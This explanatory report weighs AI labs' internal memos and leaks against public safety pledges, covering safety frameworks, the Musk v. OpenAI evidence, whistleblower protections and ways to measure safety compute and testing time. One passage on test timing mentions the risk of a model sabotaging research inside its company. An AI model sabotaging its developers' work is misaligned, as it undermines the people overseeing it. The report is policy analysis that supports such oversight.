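# Internal Memos and Public Pledges as Evidence of AI Labs' Safety Intentions

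## What is being compared, and what it should predict

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. The best-known Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Chinese ones include Zhipu and DeepSeek. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

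AI labs make public promises about safety. Their leaders also discuss safety with staff in memos, emails and meetings, and some of what they say reaches the press or a courtroom. People who have to predict what a lab will do next, such as regulators, investors and researchers weighing job offers, can read both, but the two are not always consistent.

Outsiders have to guess because they see little of what happens inside the labs. In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how good their protective measures are, and have only weak duties to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. The letter was advocacy for whistleblower protections,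 but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor emerging risks.

California's law now requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and to send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in using their own models internally. The published procedures must cover ten topics, but these don't include how much money, staff or computing power goes to safety.

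Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, described one effort to collect documents. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, assembled legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters to form a picture of OpenAI and the people who run it. Most of the material was already public, but the groups added the compilation and an argument about what it meant.

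### Pledges, internal statements and resources

A *public pledge* is a company's statement to outsiders that it will do, fund or refrain from something for the sake of safety. For example, in December 2026 six companies promised the US government that each would form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

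An *internal statement* is anything said to staff, managers or directors and not formally published, such as a memo, chat message, email, staff letter or remark at an all-hands meeting. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported on company emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing of models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Those emails are still internal statements after the newspaper's report, because their senders were writing to colleagues. A letter that management addresses to staff and gives to the press the same day is a mixed case, an *open internal letter*, and deserves more suspicion than a leaked email.

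*Resource allocation* means how a lab distributes its computing power, money, staff, testing time and decision rights. Computing power, or *compute*, is the processing capacity a lab uses to train, test and run its models, and it is usually the scarcest of these resources. Decision rights, which are easy to overlook, determine, for example, whether the head of a safety team can delay a product launch or only advise against it.

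A company can keep a pledge while allocating little to it. As Stan reports the wording, two people with no say over releases would satisfy the December promise of a monitoring team. The allocation is the number of engineers the company assigns, the computing time they get, and what happens when they object.

### Belief, intention and conduct

Readers of these documents tend to confuse what leaders believe, what they intend, and what the company later does. OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of principles, helps distinguish them. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In the charter, OpenAI stated a belief, its worry that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It also stated an intention to "stop competing with and start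 assisting" a safety-conscious project with compatible values if that project came close to building AGI first.

A few lines further down in the charter, OpenAI also committed itself to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it thought policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. A person who fears a race can decide to leave it or to win it, and the charter contains elements of both. A leader's sincere alarm about AI, however well documented, is therefore poor evidence of how a lab will spend its money.

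A sincere intention also doesn't guarantee later conduct. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new set of principles that OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026, omits the 2018 charter's promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That reading is plausible but slightly stronger than the text supports. Altman neither mentioned nor withdrew the charter, and he still expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with other AGI projects on safety problems before going further. Either way, someone could have correctly judged the 2018 promise sincere and still been wrong to rely on it eight years later.

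People often fail to act on their intentions because someone else controls the resources. A research director may fully intend to run a large safety programme, but whether it happens depends on the *budget holder*, the person who can grant or refuse the computers and staff. A frank memo from someone without that power may be excellent evidence of what its author thinks but almost no help in predicting next year's budget.

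This report tests memos and pledges against what the company later does, especially how it allocates resources. Outsiders cannot inspect beliefs, and people revise their accounts of what they once intended. Outsiders can check conduct, using evidence such as head counts, release dates, departures, court exhibits and securities filings. They can also judge memos and pledges by the same standard, by turning each into a prediction and seeing which came closer. Allocating resources also requires giving something up, which making a statement does not, because a chip running safety tests this week is not training the next product.

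The test has weaknesses, partly because conduct has many causes. A company may miss a target because a supplier failed or a new chief executive arrived, so a broken promise does not prove that anyone lied. A company may also keep a promise only because a law compels it. Spending measures effort rather than safety, since a large team can do useless work. The worst difficulty is a practical one, because labs publish little about their internal budgets, and for many promises there is too little evidence to tell whether the company kept them.

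### The main public pledges

Company charters came first. Under its charter, OpenAI owed its "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and was to give way to a rival in the case described above. The charter included a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years, but left the details to case-by-case agreements. No outside body had a role in enforcing it.

In July 2023 the US government obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The seven companies agreed to have insiders and independent experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*), to share information about risks, and to protect their unreleased *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also agreed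 to reward outsiders who report flaws, make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, prioritise research on harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined in September.

Two clauses in that text limit what a forecaster can infer from it. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded the products people were already using. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The wording on resources is loose, with companies promising to "invest" in security and support "empowering trust and safety teams" without specifying a sum or share. OpenAI's promise that year to give 20% of its compute to safety research stands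 out because it included a specific figure.

Before hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023, the British government encouraged labs to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, promised to do so by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

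Each company that signed at Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, that stated the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is far more demanding than anything in the White House text, though the signers set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". They also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to meeting these commitments, but did not define "sufficient". They reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly gave their reasons.

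A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The idea came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have each written one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies published between September 2023 and December 2025. Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signers are among those companies.

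Under most frameworks, the company names a capability that would pose a severe risk, tests its models for it at set points, and adds protections as a model gets close to it. OpenAI's version has two levels. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, a model could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, so the safeguards must be in place while the company is still building it.

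The frameworks differ most on the promises that would be hardest to keep. METR found that all twelve companies describe protections at release and some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. All twelve also provide for revising the policy, which is sensible in a young field but means that each company can rewrite its own pledges.

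On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a further pledge, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It asked them to adopt internal controls over their models, staff and empower a team to monitor those controls, accept independent audits, and have a board committee review progress. In December the companies accepted deadlines, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. They are due to set up the monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held the board review by the same day. The pledges remain voluntary, Stan noted, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even so, these pledges are among the easiest to check,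 because they set dates for specific actions such as hiring an auditor.

The Dumfries House Principles are at the other extreme. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed them in Britain in the same month. They call for developers to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep people in control of it. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone to anything.

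### Franker in private, or bound in public

Many readers of leaked documents assume that people are franker in private. An executive addressing regulators, customers and investors wants their approval, and so has good reason to emphasize how careful the company is. The same executive has to tell engineers what to work on, and it is hard to mislead engineers about who is getting chips when they are waiting for chips themselves. Contracts also keep frank criticism inside the company. *A Right to Warn* objects that confidentiality agreements kept its signers from voicing concerns to anyone except the company.

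In an example from Nolan's article, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told staffers in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and her colleague Ilya Sutskever expressed a similar doubt. The journalist Karen Hao made these remarks public. They were more pointed than anything a serving executive would normally put in a press release. But both are judgements about a person, and forecasting staff or compute from them would take several more steps.

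There are also reasons to discount private statements. Leaders need things from their employees, above all that they stay, so a reassuring memo to a worried safety team is an attempt to persuade. Some leaders also write memos expecting them to leak. And people are sometimes candid in public. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future highly capable AI, left for Anthropic in 2024, he posted that safety culture had taken "a back seat to shiny products". The fact that he had left OpenAI may matter more here than the fact that he spoke publicly.

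The rival view is that public pledges constrain companies because breaking them has consequences. Reporters can quote a broken pledge for years, and employees who joined because of it may leave. A chief executive can reverse an internal memo the next day without telling anyone outside the company. California has now added legal consequences for public commitments. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, publish any material change within 30 days along with a justification, and not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The last rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

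How much this binds a company depends on the pledge. The California law holds companies to frameworks that they draft themselves and may weaken if they explain why. Duball reports no enforcement mechanism for the September accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, a company's lawyers will also want it to promise less, and one would expect them to write phrases like "sufficient resources".

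The two views concern different things, and both could be right. A memo may reveal what a leader wants when writing it, while a pledge changes the consequences of acting on that wish later. The views make different predictions when a memo and a pledge conflict over the same resource, such as money or chips. If private candour matters more, the company's use of that resource should match the memo. If public commitment matters more, it should match the pledge, and we should see companies keep promises with a date, a number or a penalty attached more often than vague ones.

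## Establishing who wrote a document, for whom, and how it became public

Before comparing a memo with a pledge, a reader should check the memo's *provenance* in this order: whether the text is authentic and complete, when the author wrote it relative to the outcome, who the author was, who the author expected would read it, and who released it and why. This order saves work because there's no point in analysing the motives behind a misquoted memo.

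### Five checks

A genuine document can still mislead when someone quotes only part of it. In the lawsuit *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission, and his lawyers obtained the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*, Brockman called the company's nonprofit commitment "a lie" in the journal. The longer passage in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) is conditional. Brockman wrote that he could not promise to stay a nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) OpenAI also pointed out that the lawyers had quoted Musk's wish for an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" but left out the rest of the sentence, where he asked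 how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation.

But OpenAI chose its extracts too. Its version of the journal entry marks an omission in the middle, and its commentary quotes lines from the entry that don't appear in the extract. Anyone who has only a quoted phrase should look for the whole sentence, then the whole page, and should be wary of basing a forecast on the phrase alone.

The date of writing matters because a statement can count as a prediction only if its author made it before the outcome. Brockman wrote his notes in November 2017 and OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, so a reader can test the notes against that event. OpenAI's commentary on them dates from January 2026, when the company was preparing for trial and already knew the outcome. The release date also matters because the public read the notes more than eight years after Brockman wrote them,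 too late to use them to forecast what OpenAI would do in 2018.

Authors are most reliable about what they witnessed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the case, applied a strict version of this rule in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She excluded testimony that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article about the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023, because none of the witnesses had written it. She allowed questions about an article in *The Economist* because two witnesses, the former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had written it. Swift (2026) reported that during the trial the judge said she would strike an aide's testimony about Musk's bid to buy OpenAI because the aide had no personal knowledge of the bid. Forecasters can use second-hand material that a court would reject, but they should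 also ask whether the author witnessed what the document describes. Where Brockman's journal records Musk's words, for example, it is evidence of what Brockman heard.

The size of the expected audience affects how frankly people write. If each recipient of a message independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it to a reporter, the chance that a message to *n* people leaks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.1% for one colleague and about 95% for a company of 3,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but any chief executive of a large lab will know that leaks become more likely as the audience grows. A message to thousands of employees is therefore nearly public, and its author will usually have written it with outside readers in mind. This applies to the memos that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sends to its staff.

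Someone writing a diary or a note to one colleague has less reason to perform for strangers, but the contents may still be untrue or unsettled. People use diaries to try out ideas that they later drop, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that Brockman's entries were reflective writing of this kind. Private messages can also be attempts at persuasion. In February 2023 Altman texted Musk "You're my hero" and, in the same exchange, complained about Musk's public attacks on OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Altman presumably wanted the attacks to stop, so the compliment is poor evidence of what he thought of Musk. Executives who followed the trial now know that a court can expose their diaries and texts, and may write more guardedly.

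The last thing to check is who released the document, since it is often not the author. Musk's lawyers released the lines from Brockman's journal that hurt him most, and OpenAI then released longer passages that hurt him less. Each side's motive affects which pages outsiders have seen, though not what Brockman wrote in 2017, so a reader should ask whether the releaser would also have released a page that pointed the other way.

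### Budget holders and the people they refuse

The most important distinction among authors is between those who control a budget and those who have to ask for resources. When a chief executive tells staff that a safety team will get more chips next quarter, that is evidence of intention. The reader has to judge whether the executive means it, and whether anything, such as a rival's product launch, is likely to change the decision before then.

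When an employee complains that the budget holder refused them resources, the complaint is testimony about what the company has already done, so readers don't need to guess whether it will follow through. But the employee may not have seen how the company treated other teams. Suppose a safety lead asked for 1,000 chips and got 200. The lead knows this, but may not know that a product team asked for 5,000 and got 500, in which case the company was treating safety research relatively well. Jan Leike, who did not set OpenAI's budget, gave testimony of this kind in his 2024 post about the company's safety culture.

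To forecast from a researcher's complaint about a refusal, readers must also assume that the people who refused are still in charge and still face the same pressures, while forecasting from an executive's promise means assuming the executive will keep it this time. Readers often confuse the two and treat a researcher's angry memo as though it revealed the company's plans.

A person's role can change. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million over several years, and during that time he spoke about funding as a budget holder. When he testified in court about what OpenAI's leaders did later, he had lost that role and owned a competitor, xAI.

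### What each channel distorts

Press leaks tend to reveal conflict rather than routine material such as budget tables, because an employee decides which document to pass on and a reporter decides which lines to print. In July 2025, anonymous insiders gave *Business Insider* internal documents and Slack messages about an xAI project that had asked more than 200 employees to film their faces to train Grok, the company's chatbot. The leakers were worried about how their likenesses would be used, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies. The material was reasonable to leak, but it is little help in predicting how xAI will test its models.

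In long investigations, reporters make a further selection of material. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the 16,000-word article about Altman that Farrow and Marantz had just published in *The New Yorker*. The programme's summary praises the article as a "cohesive narrative with receipts". The evidence may well be sound, but the reporters had to leave things out to make the narrative cohesive.

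An absence of known leaks is hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of leaks at DeepSeek or Zhipu (now Z.ai). In its grading notes, the institute treats a low number of leaks as a sign that a company deals with concerns internally. It could just as well mean that employees are afraid or don't know any reporters.

People who write resignation letters usually know their subject, and some give up money to speak. But they are also explaining a decision they have just made, often when they are angriest, and some are about to join a competitor. Friendly letters are less informative than they look, because a departing employee may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

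A dissenter who expects a fight with management may keep notes for the board or for a lawyer. These notes tend to record dates and exact words accurately, because the author wrote them at the time and knew that others would challenge them. But the author is building a case and has little reason to record events that weaken it, such as a meeting where the chief executive gave in. The best check is another participant's record of the same meetings.

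**Open internal letters.** Management writes letters like those of Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie for investors, officials and recruits as well as for staff. These letters exaggerate unity and ambition, and their promises deserve about as much trust as a public pledge. Their statements about current work deserve more trust, because the employees who do that work would notice false ones.

Transcripts of investor meetings cover resource allocation more often than other sources do, because investors ask where the money goes. But the speaker wants the investors' money and will tend to present safety as a cheap precaution or a selling point. The law punishes companies for deceiving investors about facts, so claims about last year's spending are safer to rely on than claims about next year's. The text itself can be unreliable, because many such transcripts are really one attendee's notes, sometimes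 in translation, and the company may never have confirmed them.

### Court discovery and the Musk trial

In an American lawsuit, *discovery* is the stage before trial when each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents. It produces the most private records that outsiders see, and neither the people who wrote them nor a sympathetic colleague chose to release them. The documents are also likely to be genuine, since the people who wrote them can be questioned about them under oath. But the selection is distorted, because lawyers request documents that bear on their legal claims and then exhibit the ones that help their client.

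Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Over three weeks, the two sides showed the jury hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, text messages and diary entries (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyers used Brockman's journal to argue that OpenAI's leaders had planned to profit from a charity. OpenAI's lawyers looked for documents showing that Musk had done what he accused others of doing. *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026) reports that they showed the jury an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, another of his companies, that he had "no problem" with attempts to recruit OpenAI's staff.

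Each side also tried to keep documents out, and often succeeded. At Musk's request, the judge excluded the documents showing that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to OpenAI's restructuring, along with a law firm's findings about Altman's dismissal. At OpenAI's request, she excluded a former executive's posts of 17 May 2024 about his reasons for leaving because she classed them as *hearsay*, statements made outside court that a party offers as proof of what they assert. An outsider who reads only the trial exhibits will therefore miss some of the best material for both sides.

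Some material became public that the jury did not see. The judge refused most of the sealing requests she considered in her pretrial order. Two days before jury selection, Musk texted Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman suggested dropping the claims against individuals, Musk threatened to make him and Altman "the most hated men in America". The judge ruled the exchange inadmissible, but it became public through a court filing.

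The exhibits are of limited use for studying safety budgets, mainly because Musk's claims concerned a charity's mission, money and control. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety, but the judge made it clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. Musk's expert on AI safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices. The exhibits therefore contain far more evidence about who wanted to own OpenAI in 2017 than about how it has since divided its computing power.

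The verdict also did not settle what the documents meant. On 18 May, a nine-member jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the decision as her own. A *statute of limitations* sets a deadline for suing, three years in this case, and the court dismisses a late claim whether or not the defendant did anything wrong. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the jurors evidently believed that Musk had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. They did not have to decide whether that conduct broke a promise.

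The jury did not find that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", though OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the verdict confirmed this. Musk's supporters may also be tempted to overstate the judge's January ruling. She cited Brockman's journal when she let the case go to trial, and wrote that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", but she decided only that the claim deserved a trial, not that it was true. Musk said he would appeal. Forecasters can use the documents from the trial, but they have to interpret them without the court's help.

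### What employees are free to disclose

Most internal evidence reaches the public only if a current or former employee decides to release it, and companies can make that decision expensive. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount the case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and argue that AI companies have unusual leverage over their employees, because much of an employee's pay comes as shares in a private company, which they can often sell only in sales that the company organises.

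Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, but Meta still enforces such clauses. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Even an unenforceable agreement can keep people quiet. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know that the terms are unenforceable, as Sayidali and colleagues note.

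Companies' whistleblowing policies vary widely. The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, two of which bear directly on how many internal documents become public. One is whether the policy states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. The other is whether it protects employees who go to the media responsibly after other channels have failed, or when the danger is imminent.

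| Company | Overall score | Exception to confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | Protection for going to the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 9 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Mistral | 0.5 each | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu | 0 each | 0 | 0 |

The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so some zeros may reflect secrecy rather than a missing policy. Google's scores are based on its answers to a survey, because it publishes no policy specific to DeepMind. The scores also measure what companies have written down, which can differ from how they treat people. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders have no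 good way to tell who is right.

The law has begun to protect whistleblowers, though mainly those who report to the authorities. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the rules in force in California since the start of 2026. Any employee can report a violation of the law to the government, including a lab's false statement about its safety framework, and the employer may not retaliate. When a danger involves no violation, the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their boards on the reports every quarter.

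LawAI finds several gaps in California's law. It leaves out contractors, although labs often hire them to attack and evaluate models. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is trivial for these companies, though the employee can also sue for damages. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who is eligible for protection. In the European Union, protection against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*.

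In August 2026, the US still had no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The act would cover contractors and protect warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" even where no law has been broken. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the act in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but note that it would not stop companies from imposing confidentiality agreements, and would stop them from enforcing one only after an employee had made a protected report. US securities regulators already treat imposing such agreements as a violation in the financial industry.

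Safety researchers face a further problem because raising concerns is their job. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, warns in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that employers may argue that such people were "merely doing their job" and so do not count as whistleblowers. The author of a safety team's routine memo objecting to a launch may therefore have the weakest legal protection, though this is the kind of document a forecaster would most like to read.

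California's law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The federal bill wouldn't cover disclosures to the public either, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect those too. As these protections spread, more internal evidence may reach officials who have no duty to publish it. The memos that reach newspapers will still come mostly from people who stay anonymous or have left the company.

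## Turning a statement into a forecast and checking it

A statement can turn out wrong only if it rules something out, and most of what AI companies write about safety rules out very little. To make a statement testable, a reader has to fill in five things: the amount of a resource the company will provide, the total to measure that amount against, the team or project that will receive it, the deadline, and the conditions that would excuse the company from providing it.

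When people turn a statement into a forecast, they most often forget to specify the denominator. Suppose a lab doubles the compute it gives to safety research while its total compute triples. Safety's share of compute has fallen by a third, but the lab can truthfully announce that it doubled its safety compute.

### Two pledges, rewritten

In the 2023 White House text, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked this promise by looking for company documents that named such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. This test is workable but lacks a quantity and a date, so a forecaster has to invent them. The pledge might become the forecast "By 31 December 2027, at least 5% of the company's technical staff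 will work mainly on trust and safety."

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with the company, made a far more precise pledge in March 2026, when it promised to invest at least $1 billion within 12 months. OpenAI reported this in a Future of Life Institute survey. The money is the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research.

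| | Trust and safety teams | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | None; the reader supplies 5% | At least $1 billion |
| Denominator | None; the reader supplies technical staff | A $25 billion commitment |
| Recipient | Trust and safety teams | Health and AI resilience, with no stated split |
| Deadline | None; the reader supplies 31 December 2027 | 24 March 2027 |
| Conditions | Lasts until regulation covers the same issues | None stated |

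If a company ends 2027 with 4% of its technical staff on trust and safety, the forecast in the left-hand column has failed, but the company hasn't broken its word, because the reader chose the 5% figure. The foundation's pledge doesn't specify how the money will be split, so the foundation could spend $950 million on disease and $50 million on AI resilience and still keep its promise. Anyone interested in safety needs a second forecast with their own guess at the split.

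Small differences in wording can decide whether a forecast comes true. In September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord but fall short of what Altman promised. A forecaster who had written down only "OpenAI will let in outside evaluators" would have missed that shortfall.

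Some statements leave out too much to be turned into forecasts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time. The Future of Life Institute points out that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A reader who supplied these terms would be testing their own pledge rather than the companies'. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes more broadly that AI companies don't generally make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

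It is best to leave an untestable statement unscored, as neither kept nor broken, and to forecast as if the company had said nothing. The statement may still be evidence of what its author believes. It also helps to record how many of a company's statements are untestable, since a company that wanted to be held to its promises would presumably write more testable ones.

### What to measure

Safety's share of compute would be the best single measure of priority, but it depends heavily on who classifies the spending. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs publish a breakdown every two weeks. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 4% for other research, 4% for programs that check for misuse, and 21% for serving customers, while 7% sits idle. If "other research" means safety, the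 company could honestly report its safety share as 4% of all compute, about 6% of research compute, or 8% of all compute with the misuse checks included.

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Under their rule, training a model to follow instructions more reliably would probably count as capabilities research, though a company that wanted to look careful would classify it as safety research.

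In August 2026 OpenAI said that a new safety monitoring system added about 20% in compute. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that this means 20% of the compute used for the work the system covers. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add 2% to the total. Headlines can make this figure easy to confuse with OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute for safety research.

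Headcounts come from surveys, staff profiles, job advertisements and news of departures. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the number of full-time technical staff on each of their safety research teams. Of the five that responded, only Zhipu gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions. OpenAI listed its teams and projects but not their sizes. Even a true headcount misleads if the team has no chips, or if managers have moved the safety label to people already doing the same work. Headcounts also mean less as AI does more of the research. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked.

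Spending figures come from securities filings, leaked projections and outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, has divided spending at Anthropic and the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections for 2025.

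The size of a "training compute" pledge also depends on what counts as training. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that only 9.6% of that paid for the final training runs of released models. If only those runs count, a pledge of a fifth of "training compute" could amount to less than 2% of research compute. Epoch AI also warns that spending on compute doesn't directly measure the computation done, because some work uses chips more efficiently.

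Published research is the easiest outcome to count and probably the one that makes labs look best. Labs have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret and few reasons to hide safety research, so safety's share of publications will tend to exceed its share of the work. The count also depends on publishing habits. In December 2025, OpenAI launched a blog for safety research still in progress, which would have raised its total even if its researchers did no additional work.

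The time a lab allows for testing is a good measure of how it handles commercial pressure, because every extra week delays revenue. Journalists sometimes learn the dates from testers. The Future of Life Institute asked labs for the longest period of continuous access they gave any outside evaluator before release, but it published only two answers, both "more than two weeks". The longest period may not be typical, and an evaluator can learn less from two weeks with a restricted version of a model than from three days with full access.

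The timing of the tests also matters. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026, as it had in the institute's previous survey, that outside safety tests had finished only after many of its own teams were already using the model. For risks that arise inside the company, such as a model sabotaging research, those tests came late however long they lasted. The released model may also differ from the one tested. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it.

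The last measure is the power to delay a release. Safety frameworks describe this power, but it's hard to know whether it is real until someone uses it. After tests on 7 August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, so it paused parts of its work on the model that month. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model over cyber risks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had begun releasing Astra by early September.

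That was a real delay, and it is better evidence than any clause in a framework. But OpenAI's president and chief scientist announced it themselves, so it shows that the leadership was willing to wait, not that a safety team could have made them wait. Outsiders also don't know the original release date, so they can't tell how long the delay was.

### What labs have disclosed

No lab appears to have published an externally checked figure for safety's share of its compute or spending in 2025 or 2026. The closest is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic chose this measurement to track the resources behind more capable models, not to report safety's share. It plans to let independent evaluators verify the figures.

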